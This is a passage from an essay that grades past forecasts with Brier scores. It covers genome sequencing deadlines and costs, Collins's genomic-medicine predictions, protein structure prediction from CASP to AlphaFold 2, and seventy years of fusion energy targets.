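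None of these objections included a date for the sequence, so none of the three men gets a score. Weinberg was right that only a small share of the genome codes for proteins (about 2%), but researchers have since found that some of the rest helps control gene activity. Janet Stavnezer, who had called most of the genome junk in her 1990 letter, later told the genome institute that the Human Genome Project had been "a most important and wonderful project."

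The worry about money had some basis. *The Gene Wars* records that grants for basic genetics at one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell from $187.8 million in 1989 to $159 million in 1990 before recovering. But it also estimates that about three-quarters of the genome budget was money Congress would not otherwise have given to the NIH.

### The project's deadlines

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, appointed a panel on the project that included Botstein and other skeptics. In February 1988 the panel recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, $3 billion in total. It conceded that "the needed capabilities do not yet exist" (reprinted in The Scientist's *NAS Report*), but thought the prospects of developing them were good. The panel had estimated that the project would finish in 2000 with $200 million a year and in 2025 with $50 million,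 so its forecast depended heavily on how much money Congress provided.

The panel was right, but its wording is too hedged to score. The planners' later target of 2005 can be scored. The 90/10 convention treats their timetable as 90% confident, which probably gives them too much credit. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, admitted that there had been "very little reason to be confident" about 2005 when the project began.

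In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new private company, which became Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. That autumn the public project brought its own target forward to 2003. Both teams announced drafts on 26 June 2000. The draft published the following year was 90% complete and had 150,000 gaps, according to *Why sequence the genome of every species?*. In 2003 the public project announced that it had finished, with about 99% of the gene-containing regions sequenced, as The Scientist recounts. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first gap-free human genome in 2022, adding roughly the last 8%, and a complete Y chromosome in 2023.

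| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, mid-1980s (reported later): 100 years | Not before about 2085 | Finished by the project's standard in 2003, gap-free in 2022 | 0.81 |
| Project planners, 1990: complete sequence | 2005 | 2003 | 0.01, or 0.81 if no gaps are allowed |
| Venter, 1998: sequence in three years | 2001 | Draft in 2000 | 0.01 for a draft, 0.81 for a finished sequence |
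| Public project, 1998: complete sequence | 2003 | 2003 | 0.01, or 0.81 if no gaps are allowed |

What counts as a finished genome affects the enthusiasts' scores but not Baltimore's, because his reported estimate was more than 60 years too long even by the strictest standard. Judging Venter by the draft seems fair, since Collins had described the private ventures as aiming for "a major fraction" of the genome.

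### The cost of a genome

Eric Green, who later directed the genome institute, says in Forbes' *How Human Genome Sequencing Went From $1 Billion A Pop* (2022) that the first genome cost about $1 billion. The whole project, which included other organisms and the development of new technology, cost about $2.7 billion. Repeating the sequencing was much cheaper, and the institute began tracking what that would cost at a large sequencing centre.

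| Year | Cost per human genome | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about $95 million | Genome institute's estimate |
| 2011 | about $10,000 | Genome institute's estimate |
| 2014 | $1,000 | Claim by the sequencing company Illumina |
| 2015 | about $1,200 | Genome institute's estimate |
| 2020 | $100 | Claim by the sequencing company MGI, for some users |
| 2022 | about $500 | Genome institute's estimate |
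| 2025 | $80 | Price advertised by the sequencing company Ultima Genomics |

Sellers' prices usually cover less than the institute's cost estimates, so the two don't form a single curve. The institute's estimates halved about every nine months from 2001 to 2011, and then about every two and a half years until 2022. Someone who extrapolated the first trend in 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than a dollar by 2022.

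Even Collins underestimated how quickly the cost would fall. In about 2000 he predicted that sequencing a person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030, according to a 2021 review of his forecasts in the trade magazine GEN. Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, 16 years before his deadline. The prediction scores 0.01 because it was right, though anyone who had planned around 2030 would have been badly misled. In 2010 he predicted that the cost would fall below $1,000 in three to five years. That prediction scores 0.01 by Illumina's claim but 0.81 by the institute's estimates, which were still slightly above $1,000 in late 2015.

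### Two verdicts on Collins's medical forecasts

In 2010 Collins reviewed his medical forecasts and concluded that they had all come true, with some caveats. In 2019 the physician Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth, who assessed a different list of predictions, concluded that the promises of genomic medicine had failed.

Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, took his six predictions from an old PowerPoint file.

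| Collins's forecast for 2010 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Available | 0.01 |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | Available | 0.01 |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Disputed | 0.01 or 0.81 |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, its limits fiercely debated | Both happened | 0.01 |
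| A US ban on genetic discrimination | Passed in 2008 for health insurance and employment | 0.01 |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | Still unequal | 0.01 |

His mean score is 0.01 if the third forecast counts as right and 0.14 if it counts as wrong. "Many" and "begin" are vague enough to allow either, but wrong seems the better mark. Collins conceded in the same article that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Eleven years later Laura Hercher, who researches human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN that efforts to train doctors in genetics remained "well short of the goal."

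The list is also rather cautious. Access to genetic medicine was very unlikely to become equal within a decade, and all six predictions could come true without anyone's health improving.

In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth assessed progress against a diagram from Collins's 1999 lecture. The diagram starts with finding the genes behind a disease and leads to diagnostic tests, matching drugs to patients, prevention, gene therapy and new drugs. They found little success at any stage outside rare diseases and a few special uses. Trials had shown no benefit from using genetic tests to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A review of 18 studies did not support the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risks. Joyner and Paneth found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health.

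Most of this evidence is strong, but the diagram is a poor forecast to grade. Its time axis has no years, and Collins's caption said that new gene and drug therapies would generally need many more years of research. Joyner and Paneth took their dates from two other sources. One was a scene in the lecture, set in 2010, in which a young smoker learns that his genes raise his risk of lung cancer sixfold and quits smoking. By 2019, researchers had found no gene with that effect. The other was Collins's remark in 2000 that "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine." That hadn't happened by 2020, but the forecast can't be scored because Collins said "perhaps."

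Other forecasts Collins made around 2000 are specific enough to test and more ambitious than his PowerPoint list.

| Forecast, from about 2000 | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy will succeed for a few conditions | 2010 | The two US approvals counted by GEN came in 2017 and 2019 | 0.81, if success means approval |
| Predicting drug response from genes will be standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Testing before prescribing was still relatively rare | 0.81 |
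| Gene-based "designer drugs" will be reaching the market for diabetes, hypertension, mental illness and many other conditions | 2020 | Some for cancer, cystic fibrosis and high cholesterol, but not across the diseases named | 0.81 |
| Every tumour will "likely" get a molecular fingerprint to guide treatment | 2020 | Common for some cancers, far from universal | Wrong, not scored |

Skeptics of the medical promises are harder to score. The US government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied to the 1999 lecture that Collins was optimistic about the data doctors would have by 2010, and that there was little investment in the studies needed to supply it. The office was right to worry, but it made no definite prediction, so it has no score. Anyone who had answered "won't" to the three scored forecasts in the table would have received 0.01 for each.

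### Why medicine took longer

Researchers knew the size of the sequencing job from the start, but the medical job turned out to be much larger than expected. Collins and colleagues wrote in about 2000 that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Joyner and Paneth reported that later studies had linked diabetes and other common conditions to many hundreds of gene variants each, which together explain only a small part of who gets ill. This looks like what Clarke called a failure of imagination, although here enthusiasts made the mistake rather than skeptics.

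Cheaper sequencing couldn't fix the other problems. According to GEN, many doctors didn't know how to act on the results of drug-response tests, and insurers didn't always pay for them. In 2021 the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors.

Progress since then has been real but narrow. Britain approved Casgevy, the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, in November 2023, and the United States followed a month later. Doctors use it to treat sickle cell disease or a related blood disorder by removing a patient's blood stem cells, editing them and returning them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his particular mutation. Genetic tests are now routine in several areas of medicine, including cancer care and pregnancy. This progress is much closer to what Collins promised for rare diseases than for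 common ones.

He has pushed back his date for the larger change. In 2000 he expected the transformation in 15 or 20 years. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years." *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) described how genomics and other tools would transform health care over the following decade. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, his early forecasts also included an average lifespan of 90 by 2030. In 2024 life expectancy in the United States was about 79.

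## Protein folding: a decade of little progress, then a jump

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, so cheap sequencing gave biologists the order for about 180 million proteins by 2020. They knew the shapes of only about 170,000, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Working out one shape by experiment could take years and require multimillion-dollar equipment.

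Biologists therefore wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence. Christian Anfinsen had argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that this should be possible in theory, because the sequence should fully determine the shape.

### Levinthal's argument

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has far too many possible shapes to try them all. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) gives a simplified example with a chain of 100 amino acids. Each of the 99 links between neighbours has two angles, and each angle can take only three values. The 198 angles allow 3¹⁹⁸ shapes, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴. Checking one every nanosecond would take about 10⁷⁸ years. Levinthal's own estimate for a typical protein was 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

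Yet some real proteins fold within milliseconds, so they can't be trying every shape. Levinthal's argument rules out only brute-force search, and proteins evidently use a shortcut. Similarly, Bickerton's calculation about nitroglycerin ruled out only one way of reaching the Moon. Levinthal's argument contains no forecast about when anyone would find a shortcut, so it gets no score.

### How CASP measures progress

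Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose unpublished shapes experimenters have just found or are about to find. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

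The main score is the GDT_TS, called GDT from here on. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their true position (measured at one carbon atom in each), P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. If 35% of a protein is within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 85% within 4 and all of it within 8, the prediction scores 70.

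A random prediction scores 20 to 30, and a score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is right. The organisers informally treat 90 as competitive with experiment. Experiments contain errors too, so a score of 100 is very unlikely.

CASP avoids most of the problems with grading Kurzweil, because the test is fixed in advance and the entrants can't choose the graders.

### From 40 to 87 in four years

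| Round | Best group, hardest proteins | Best group, all proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 20 | 47 |
| 2002 | – | about 60 |
| 2016 | about 40 | about 60 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 59 | 68.5 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 92.4 |

The hardest proteins are those that don't resemble any protein of known shape, and the early figures for them are approximate. The overall median score stagnated after 2002, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* reports that in the 2014 round, 19 groups averaged only 41 on a set of hard proteins, even counting only the best of five attempts at each protein.

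The method that ended the stagnation uses evolutionary data to infer which amino acids touch in the folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so researchers can compare related proteins from many species and look for positions that change together. For years this worked badly, partly because positions can change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together. Newer statistical methods largely solved this problem by considering all the pairs at once.

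For many years, only a little over 20% of the contacts predicted by the best group were correct. That figure rose to 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks. The organisers' report on the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), called the 2016 increase one of the biggest single improvements in any CASP measure.

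DeepMind first entered in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, estimated the likely distance between each pair of amino acids, not just whether they touched. It turned those estimates into a smooth energy function and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the energy. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, worked directly from the related sequences instead of a statistical summary of them, and DeepMind trained all its parts together to produce the final shape. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was modest for a large AI model at the time.

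AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97 in the next round. In the organisers' report on that round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) called the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins."

### What people had forecast

IBM made one of the most prominent early promises in December 1999, when it announced a $100 million supercomputer called Blue Gene that would perform more than a quadrillion operations per second. Auchard reported in a Reuters story, *IBM supercomputer "Blue Gene" to probe gene mysteries*, that the machine would take up to five years to build and would "initially be used to model how proteins fold." Peterson (1999) described the project more cautiously as "exploratory" in a Science News article, *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*.

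IBM says Blue Gene did take five years and $100 million. But in November 2004 it ran at about 71 trillion operations per second on the standard benchmark, roughly a fourteenth of the promised speed. No supercomputer passed a quadrillion operations per second on that benchmark until 2008. IBM had promised to simulate folding, not to predict shapes from sequences, so the flat CASP scores of those years don't count against its forecast, though they do suggest that faster computers alone weren't enough to improve shape prediction.

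The best-known evidence of skepticism dates from after the advance. In DeepMind's 2020 announcement, the structural biologist and Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted." His remark shows that a well-placed observer was surprised, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

The CASP organisers' decision in 2008 to add a category for refining rough predictions is better evidence of what people expected beforehand. They added it because they believed that methods based on known sequences and shapes would eventually hit a limit, and that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this assumption appeared to be wrong. None of the refined predictions in 2020 came close to what AlphaFold 2 had produced directly.

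The most informative forecast came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered the 2018 contest himself. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he estimated that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 times as much progress as an average recent round. The second-placed group had improved by almost exactly the average amount, and AlphaFold had added nearly as much again. If this pace continued, he wrote, predicting a protein's overall shape could "perhaps" be called solved in four years, with a mean score of about 85. He saw no real reason to expect the pace to continue without new ideas. He also thought people were leaving the conference a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

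Two years later, some people on Twitter quoted this as a successful prediction. AlQuraishi disagreed. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, though he hadn't published that date. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed its median score was around 80. He also noted that his expectations for 2022 were about right for the next-best group, so he had mainly failed to foresee DeepMind's second jump.

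| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1999: Blue Gene built within five years | December 2004 | First machine built | 0.01 |
| IBM, 1999: more than a quadrillion operations per second | December 2004 | About 71 trillion | 0.81 |
| CASP organisers, 2008: atomic accuracy will need physical simulation | None | AlphaFold 2 did without it in 2020 | Wrong, not scored |
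| AlQuraishi, 2018: overall shape "perhaps" solved in four years | 2022 | Solved in 2020 | Right, not scored |
| AlQuraishi, 2018, unpublished: most proteins above 90 only in the late 2020s | Not before about 2027 | Median of 92.4 in 2020 | Wrong, not scored |

AlphaFold 2 did use physical simulation to tidy up the finished shape, but this changed the prediction only slightly. AlQuraishi's unpublished forecast would have scored 0.81. Leaving it out is a little unfair to forecasters who publish their expectations, but counting it would penalise him for his honesty.

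AlphaFold 2 seems to have arrived sooner than experts expected. A survey of structural biologists conducted before 2018 would be much stronger evidence for that than later recollections.

### Would the trend have predicted it?

A forecaster in 2016 could have extrapolated from past CASP scores instead of asking experts, but the forecast would have depended on which scores and years they picked.

| Trend extended | Forecast for 2020 | Actual score in 2020 | When the trend reaches that score |
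|---|---|---|---|
| All proteins, flat since 2002 | about 60 | 92 | Never |
| Hardest proteins, average rate from 1994 to 2016 | 44 | 87 | About 2068 |
| Hardest proteins, faster rate of the last few rounds before 2018 | 61 | 87 | 2026 round |
| Hardest proteins, rate from 2016 to 2018 | 78 | 87 | 2022 round |

The third row uses AlQuraishi's estimate that progress in 2018 was 1.8 times the usual. AlphaFold gained about 19 points on the hardest proteins that year, so a usual round would have gained about 10.5. This figure is rough because AlQuraishi used means and the scores here are medians. Our World in Data has the yearly best scores from 2006 to 2020, which could be used to fit a better line.

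All three trends available in 2016 would have led to the forecast "won't reach 87 by 2020," which scores 0.81, though the third would have been six years late and the second almost half a century. By 2018, simply extending the latest jump gave a forecast within 9 points of the 2020 score, but it relied on a single round, and AlQuraishi had good reasons to doubt that DeepMind could repeat the jump.

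The accuracy of predicted contacts would have been a better guide. It rose by 20 percentage points between 2014 and 2016, and another rise of that size would have brought it to 67% in 2018, close to the actual 70%. Someone who followed this measure in 2016 could have seen that the method was improving quickly while the overall scores still looked flat. But it is easy to pick the right measure in hindsight. Refinement, for example, had also improved substantially in earlier rounds but then stalled.

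A forecast that extrapolated the 2020 jump would also have failed, because scores were already close to their ceiling. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no obvious progress on single proteins between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. The best score on a stricter version of GDT rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but the score of ColabFold, a widely used program based on AlphaFold 2, rose from 64.7 to 72.2 with only minor updates, so the gains probably came from easier proteins in 2024.

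### The folding process is still unexplained

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein ends up in, but doesn't explain how the chain gets there. Critics who said in 2020 that protein folding remained unsolved in this sense were right. AlQuraishi agreed and wrote that explaining the process might take 5, 10 or 100 years. Saplakoglu (2024) reported in Quanta magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* that the AI tools still couldn't simulate how proteins change through time.

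People who expected slow progress on predicting protein shapes were still wrong. CASP had tested shape prediction since 1994, and predicting a protein's shape turned out not to require explaining how it folds. The two questions need separate scores, even though people call both "protein folding."

In another forecast, AlQuraishi said that most of the other gaps, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, had become engineering problems. He gave no date, but progress since then supports him. In 2021, DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins and reported that it predicted their interactions accurately about 70% of the time. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, also handles DNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs.

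### Drugs and designed proteins

The medical forecasts were bolder but vaguer. Fortune (2020) wrote that AlphaFold would "likely" bring new medicines to market sooner, "potentially shaving years and hundreds of millions of dollars in costs." Arthur Levinson, a former head of the drug company Genentech, saw "much promise for accelerating the drug discovery process." Both forecasts are hedged and lack a deadline, so neither gets a score.

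A fair test would compare the time from first laboratory work to approval for drugs started before and after AlphaFold 2. New drugs commonly take ten years or more, so most of those started after AlphaFold 2 could not have reached patients by 2026, even if it had saved their developers a couple of years. It is therefore too early to say the promise has failed. But a protein's shape mainly helps at the start, when chemists look for a molecule that will bind to it, and much of the remaining time goes on trials in patients, so there is good reason to doubt that better predictions alone would save several years.

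Experimenters benefited much sooner. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said in 2020 that AlphaFold's predictions had helped his group solve a protein structure they had been stuck on for nearly a decade.

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and the other half went to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction. Designed proteins could become drugs or parts for molecular machines. A laboratory can quickly test a forecast that software can design a protein that binds its target (a capability claim), but testing a forecast that the protein will become a medicine (a deployment claim) takes years of trials for safety and benefit.

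Google announced in 2026 that it had disbanded the AlphaFold team. Most members moved to work on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and others left or joined its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery.

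## Fusion: seventy years of missed dates and one milestone reached

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, which is how the Sun shines. Most planned reactors would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than any other fuel. Even these must be heated to around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Some machines hold the plasma in place with magnets, while others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

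Fusion forecasts cover several milestones. The first is scientific breakeven, when the fuel releases at least as much energy as the heating beams or lasers deliver to it. The next is a demonstration plant that produces electricity, followed by commercial plants that sell it routinely. Researchers reached breakeven in December 2022, decades later than early forecasts predicted, and nobody has yet built a demonstration plant.

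### Bhabha's twenty years

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner" within twenty years, according to Gateway House, an Indian research institute. Time reported the forecast as useful electric power by 1975, while Scientific American mentioned only deriving energy from controlled fusion.

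The two versions of Bhabha's forecast could get different grades. By the early 1970s, researchers had produced a tenth of a watt of fusion power for a hundredth of a second, according to a government report quoted in Dean (2004), *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. A lenient grader could accept that thousandth of a joule as controlled fusion energy. But Bhabha had also said his method would solve the world's energy problems forever. According to Time, he still predicted in 1958 that there would be fusion electricity by 1975, which did not happen.

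At the 1958 conference Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, guessed that success would not come "before the end of the 20th century." In *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* he noted that releasing fusion energy under control had proved much harder than releasing it in an explosion. He suggested that, in the meantime, hydrogen bombs could be set off underground and the trapped heat used.

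Most of the later forecasts below come from *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), which covers four decades of congressional reports.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: fusion electricity | 1975 | None | 0.81 |
| Teller, 1958: no success this century | End of 2000 | No fusion power | 0.01 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1967: feasibility shown in 10 to 11 years | 1978 | Breakeven in 2022 | 0.81 |
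| David Rose, 1968: fusion "might" reach the grid in 25 to 35 years | 2003 | None | Wrong, not scored |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1971: feasibility "possible" by 1980 with adequate funding | 1980 | Breakeven in 2022 | Wrong, not scored |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974: no demonstration plant before the late 1990s | About 1997 | None | 0.01 |
| US officials, 1976: no demonstration plant before 2005 to 2010 | 2005 | None | 0.01 |
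| Congress, 1980: demonstration plant | 2000 | None | 0.81 |
| Department of Energy, 1984: practical power 40 to 50 years off | Not before 2024, but by 2034 | None by 2024 | 0.01 for the first date, second open |
| Federal advisory panel, 1990: demonstration plant, given a larger budget | 2025 | None, and no larger budget | Void |

"Feasibility" meant roughly breakeven. Teller's score rests on the assumption that "guessed" was Time's word and not his own hedge. Rose, a fusion engineer at MIT, gave his forecast to Science News, which printed it under the headline "Power within 30 years."

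People often joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) suggests a harsher version after 60 years in the field: the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. Under that rule, the promised date slips by two years every year. Neither version fits the table closely. The forecast wait was 20 years in both 1955 and 1980, but 40 to 50 years in 1984.

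### Did fusion fail because nobody paid for it?

Fusion researchers often blame the delays on governments that wouldn't pay for the necessary machines. The best document for testing this defence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan describes five levels of effort, called Logics, each with a different completion date.

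| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: level research budget | "Might never be built" | – |
| Logic II: moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster was cheaper up to a point, because a slow program would have to pay its running costs for more years.

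Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated, in 1978 dollars. The program received $325 million in fiscal 1978 and $322 million in 1979, slightly more than Logic II required. But in 1985 it received $273 million of the $415 million required, and in 1990 it received $173 million of $613 million. From 1978 to 1998 the total was about $4.5 billion, or 29% of what Logic III would have cost. Funding therefore kept to Logic II for about two years and then dropped towards Logic I, the level at which the planners had warned that a practical system might never exist.

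The plan's dates therefore get no score. A forecast like "if you spend this much, you will have a plant by 1998" is like a bet that both sides call off when the condition fails. But anyone who repeated "a plant by 1998" without the condition was wrong, and had ignored the uncertainty about whether Congress would pay. If someone gave the plan a 90% chance of working with the funding, a 30% chance of getting it, and no chance of success otherwise, their forecast should have been 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. That would have scored 0.07, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 90%.

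In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant. It then did not appropriate the money, so it can't blame the missed date on a lack of funding. A year before the act, Congress's audit agency, GAO (1979), had warned against relying on fusion to solve near- or mid-term energy problems. That was right, though "mid-term" is too vague to score. By 1985 the energy crisis had eased, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) saw "less urgency" in developing fusion.

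Lack of money is a weaker defence for the missed breakeven date, because Congress did increase funding for a while. When officials said in 1971 that feasibility was possible by 1980 with adequate funding, Congress gave them more than they had asked for. The yearly appropriation grew almost sixfold after inflation between 1972 and 1980, and researchers still missed the date. The officials hadn't said how much funding would be "adequate," which weakens the argument that even this increase was too small.

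Congress also paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in New Jersey, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine of a type invented by Soviet scientists. Congress expected TFTR to give the first major demonstration of breakeven, but it closed in 1997 without reaching it. Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, wrote that TFTR and its European and Japanese counterparts had reached conditions "approximating" breakeven. The best of them had released only about 0.6 units of fusion energy for each unit of heating. By 2000 the European and Japanese programs were considerably larger than the American one, but they hadn't built a power plant either, so American budgets can't fully explain the missed dates.

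### The triple product

Fusion researchers can measure progress without relying on promises. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the density, temperature and confinement time that experiments had achieved. Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat.

Nuclei fuse in pairs, so fusion power rises with the square of the density n. It also depends on a reaction rate R, which increases with the temperature T. The heat loss is proportional to nT/τ, where τ is the confinement time. This gives:

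fusion power / heat loss ∝ n²R / (nT/τ) = nτR / T

Between about 10 and 20 keV (1 keV is about 12 million degrees), R rises roughly as T², so the ratio is proportional to n × T × τ, which researchers call the triple product.

ST40, a small tokamak built by the company Tokamak Energy, reached a density of 5.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 9.6 keV and an energy confinement time of 0.012 seconds. The product of these three figures is 6.3 × 10¹⁸. A tokamak at about 20 keV needs a product of roughly 10²¹ for breakeven, about 160 times as much.

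A high triple product can be misleading if the temperature is too low. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories also exceeded 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, which is much too cold for breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) advise readers in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

Progress was very fast until the 1990s. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks grew by a factor of nearly a trillion in 30 years, doubling about every nine months. TFTR passed 10 megawatts in 1994, and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached about 16 in 1997. Someone who extended the trend for a decade from TFTR's 10 megawatts would have forecast 100,000 megawatts, the output of about a hundred large power stations. JET's record run in late 2023 averaged 11.6 megawatts, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

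The triple product stalled too. TFTR set the tokamak record in 1996, and that record still stood in Wurzel and Hsu's August 2025 update. In 1997, JET achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak. Its runs in 2021 and 2023 released more total energy, 59 and 69 megajoules, but with gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. The researchers were aiming for long pulses, so the lower gains don't show that the technology had worsened.

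Progress probably stalled because each step needed a much bigger machine. A sequencing laboratory could buy one more sequencer, but the next tokamak after JET would cost billions. Congress cut the fusion budget by 32% in 1996, according to Fusion Energy Base, just as researchers needed the money. A forecaster extending the trend in 1995 should have checked whether anyone was building the next machine.

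### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a target the size of a pencil eraser, which holds a pellet of fuel. NIF's main purpose is weapons research. In 2004 Dean expected it to ignite a pellet around 2010. The official campaign had a deadline of September 2012, which the researchers missed by a wide margin.

On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. This met the US National Academies' definition of ignition, which requires the fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers deliver. By May 2025 eight shots had passed breakeven, and the best, in April 2025, had a gain of 4.13, according to Wurzel and Hsu.

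Enthusiasts correctly predicted that the fusion milestone could be reached, but their date was off by ten years. The 2012 forecast scores 0.81, though a forecast of "never" would also have been wrong.

NIF is still very far from producing electricity. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid per shot, so the 2022 shot returned about 1% of that as fusion energy and the 2025 record about 3%. A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need 750 megajoules of fusion energy per shot just to run these lasers, nearly 90 times the record. More efficient lasers would greatly reduce that figure, but in a power plant they would also have to fire several times a second.

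### Lidsky's objection

Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published *The Trouble with Fusion* in 1983. He accepted that scientists might well make deuterium and tritium burn, which he said would be "a scientific triumph," but he objected to the power plant that would use the reaction.

Deuterium-tritium fusion releases very energetic neutrons, which damage the reactor and make it radioactive. The plasma therefore needs a thick blanket and shield around it, with magnets outside those. Lidsky estimated that the plasma and the layers around it would have a radius of about five metres. He argued that such a reactor would be large, complex, expensive and unreliable, and that even if the program produced one, "no one will want it." He preferred fuels that release few or no neutrons.

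Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, answered his article, which Stacey dates to 1981, point by point. He lowered the estimated radius to three or four metres, because newer ways of running a tokamak allowed a thinner plasma. He expected better steels and vanadium alloys to withstand the neutrons for longer, though he agreed that an inner wall of ordinary stainless steel would need replacing about once a year. He conceded that the issue of complexity "remains today," but pointed out that jet airliners are complex and work well.

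Although Stacey defended fusion, his own cost estimate, on balance, supports Lidsky. He projected that fusion electricity in the middle of this century would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants and twice as much as electricity from gas, before any carbon tax or credit for easier waste disposal. But he had a strong reply to Lidsky's alternative of using other fuels, which produce 50 to 100 times less power per unit of volume at the same plasma pressure and need 25 to 50 times better confinement.

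Stronger superconducting magnets have since weakened the argument about size, because they can hold a plasma in a smaller machine. But the reactor still produces neutrons, and a smaller machine with the same output has less wall to absorb them. The Belfer Center still lists tritium as a big challenge for reactor design, maintenance and worker safety.

Lidsky's engineering claims look sound, but his forecast that nobody would want the reactor has no deadline and can't be graded until somebody builds one. Investors have put billions into fusion companies, which shows demand for the idea, but a better test would be whether the first electricity company to run such a plant orders another.

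### ITER and the private companies

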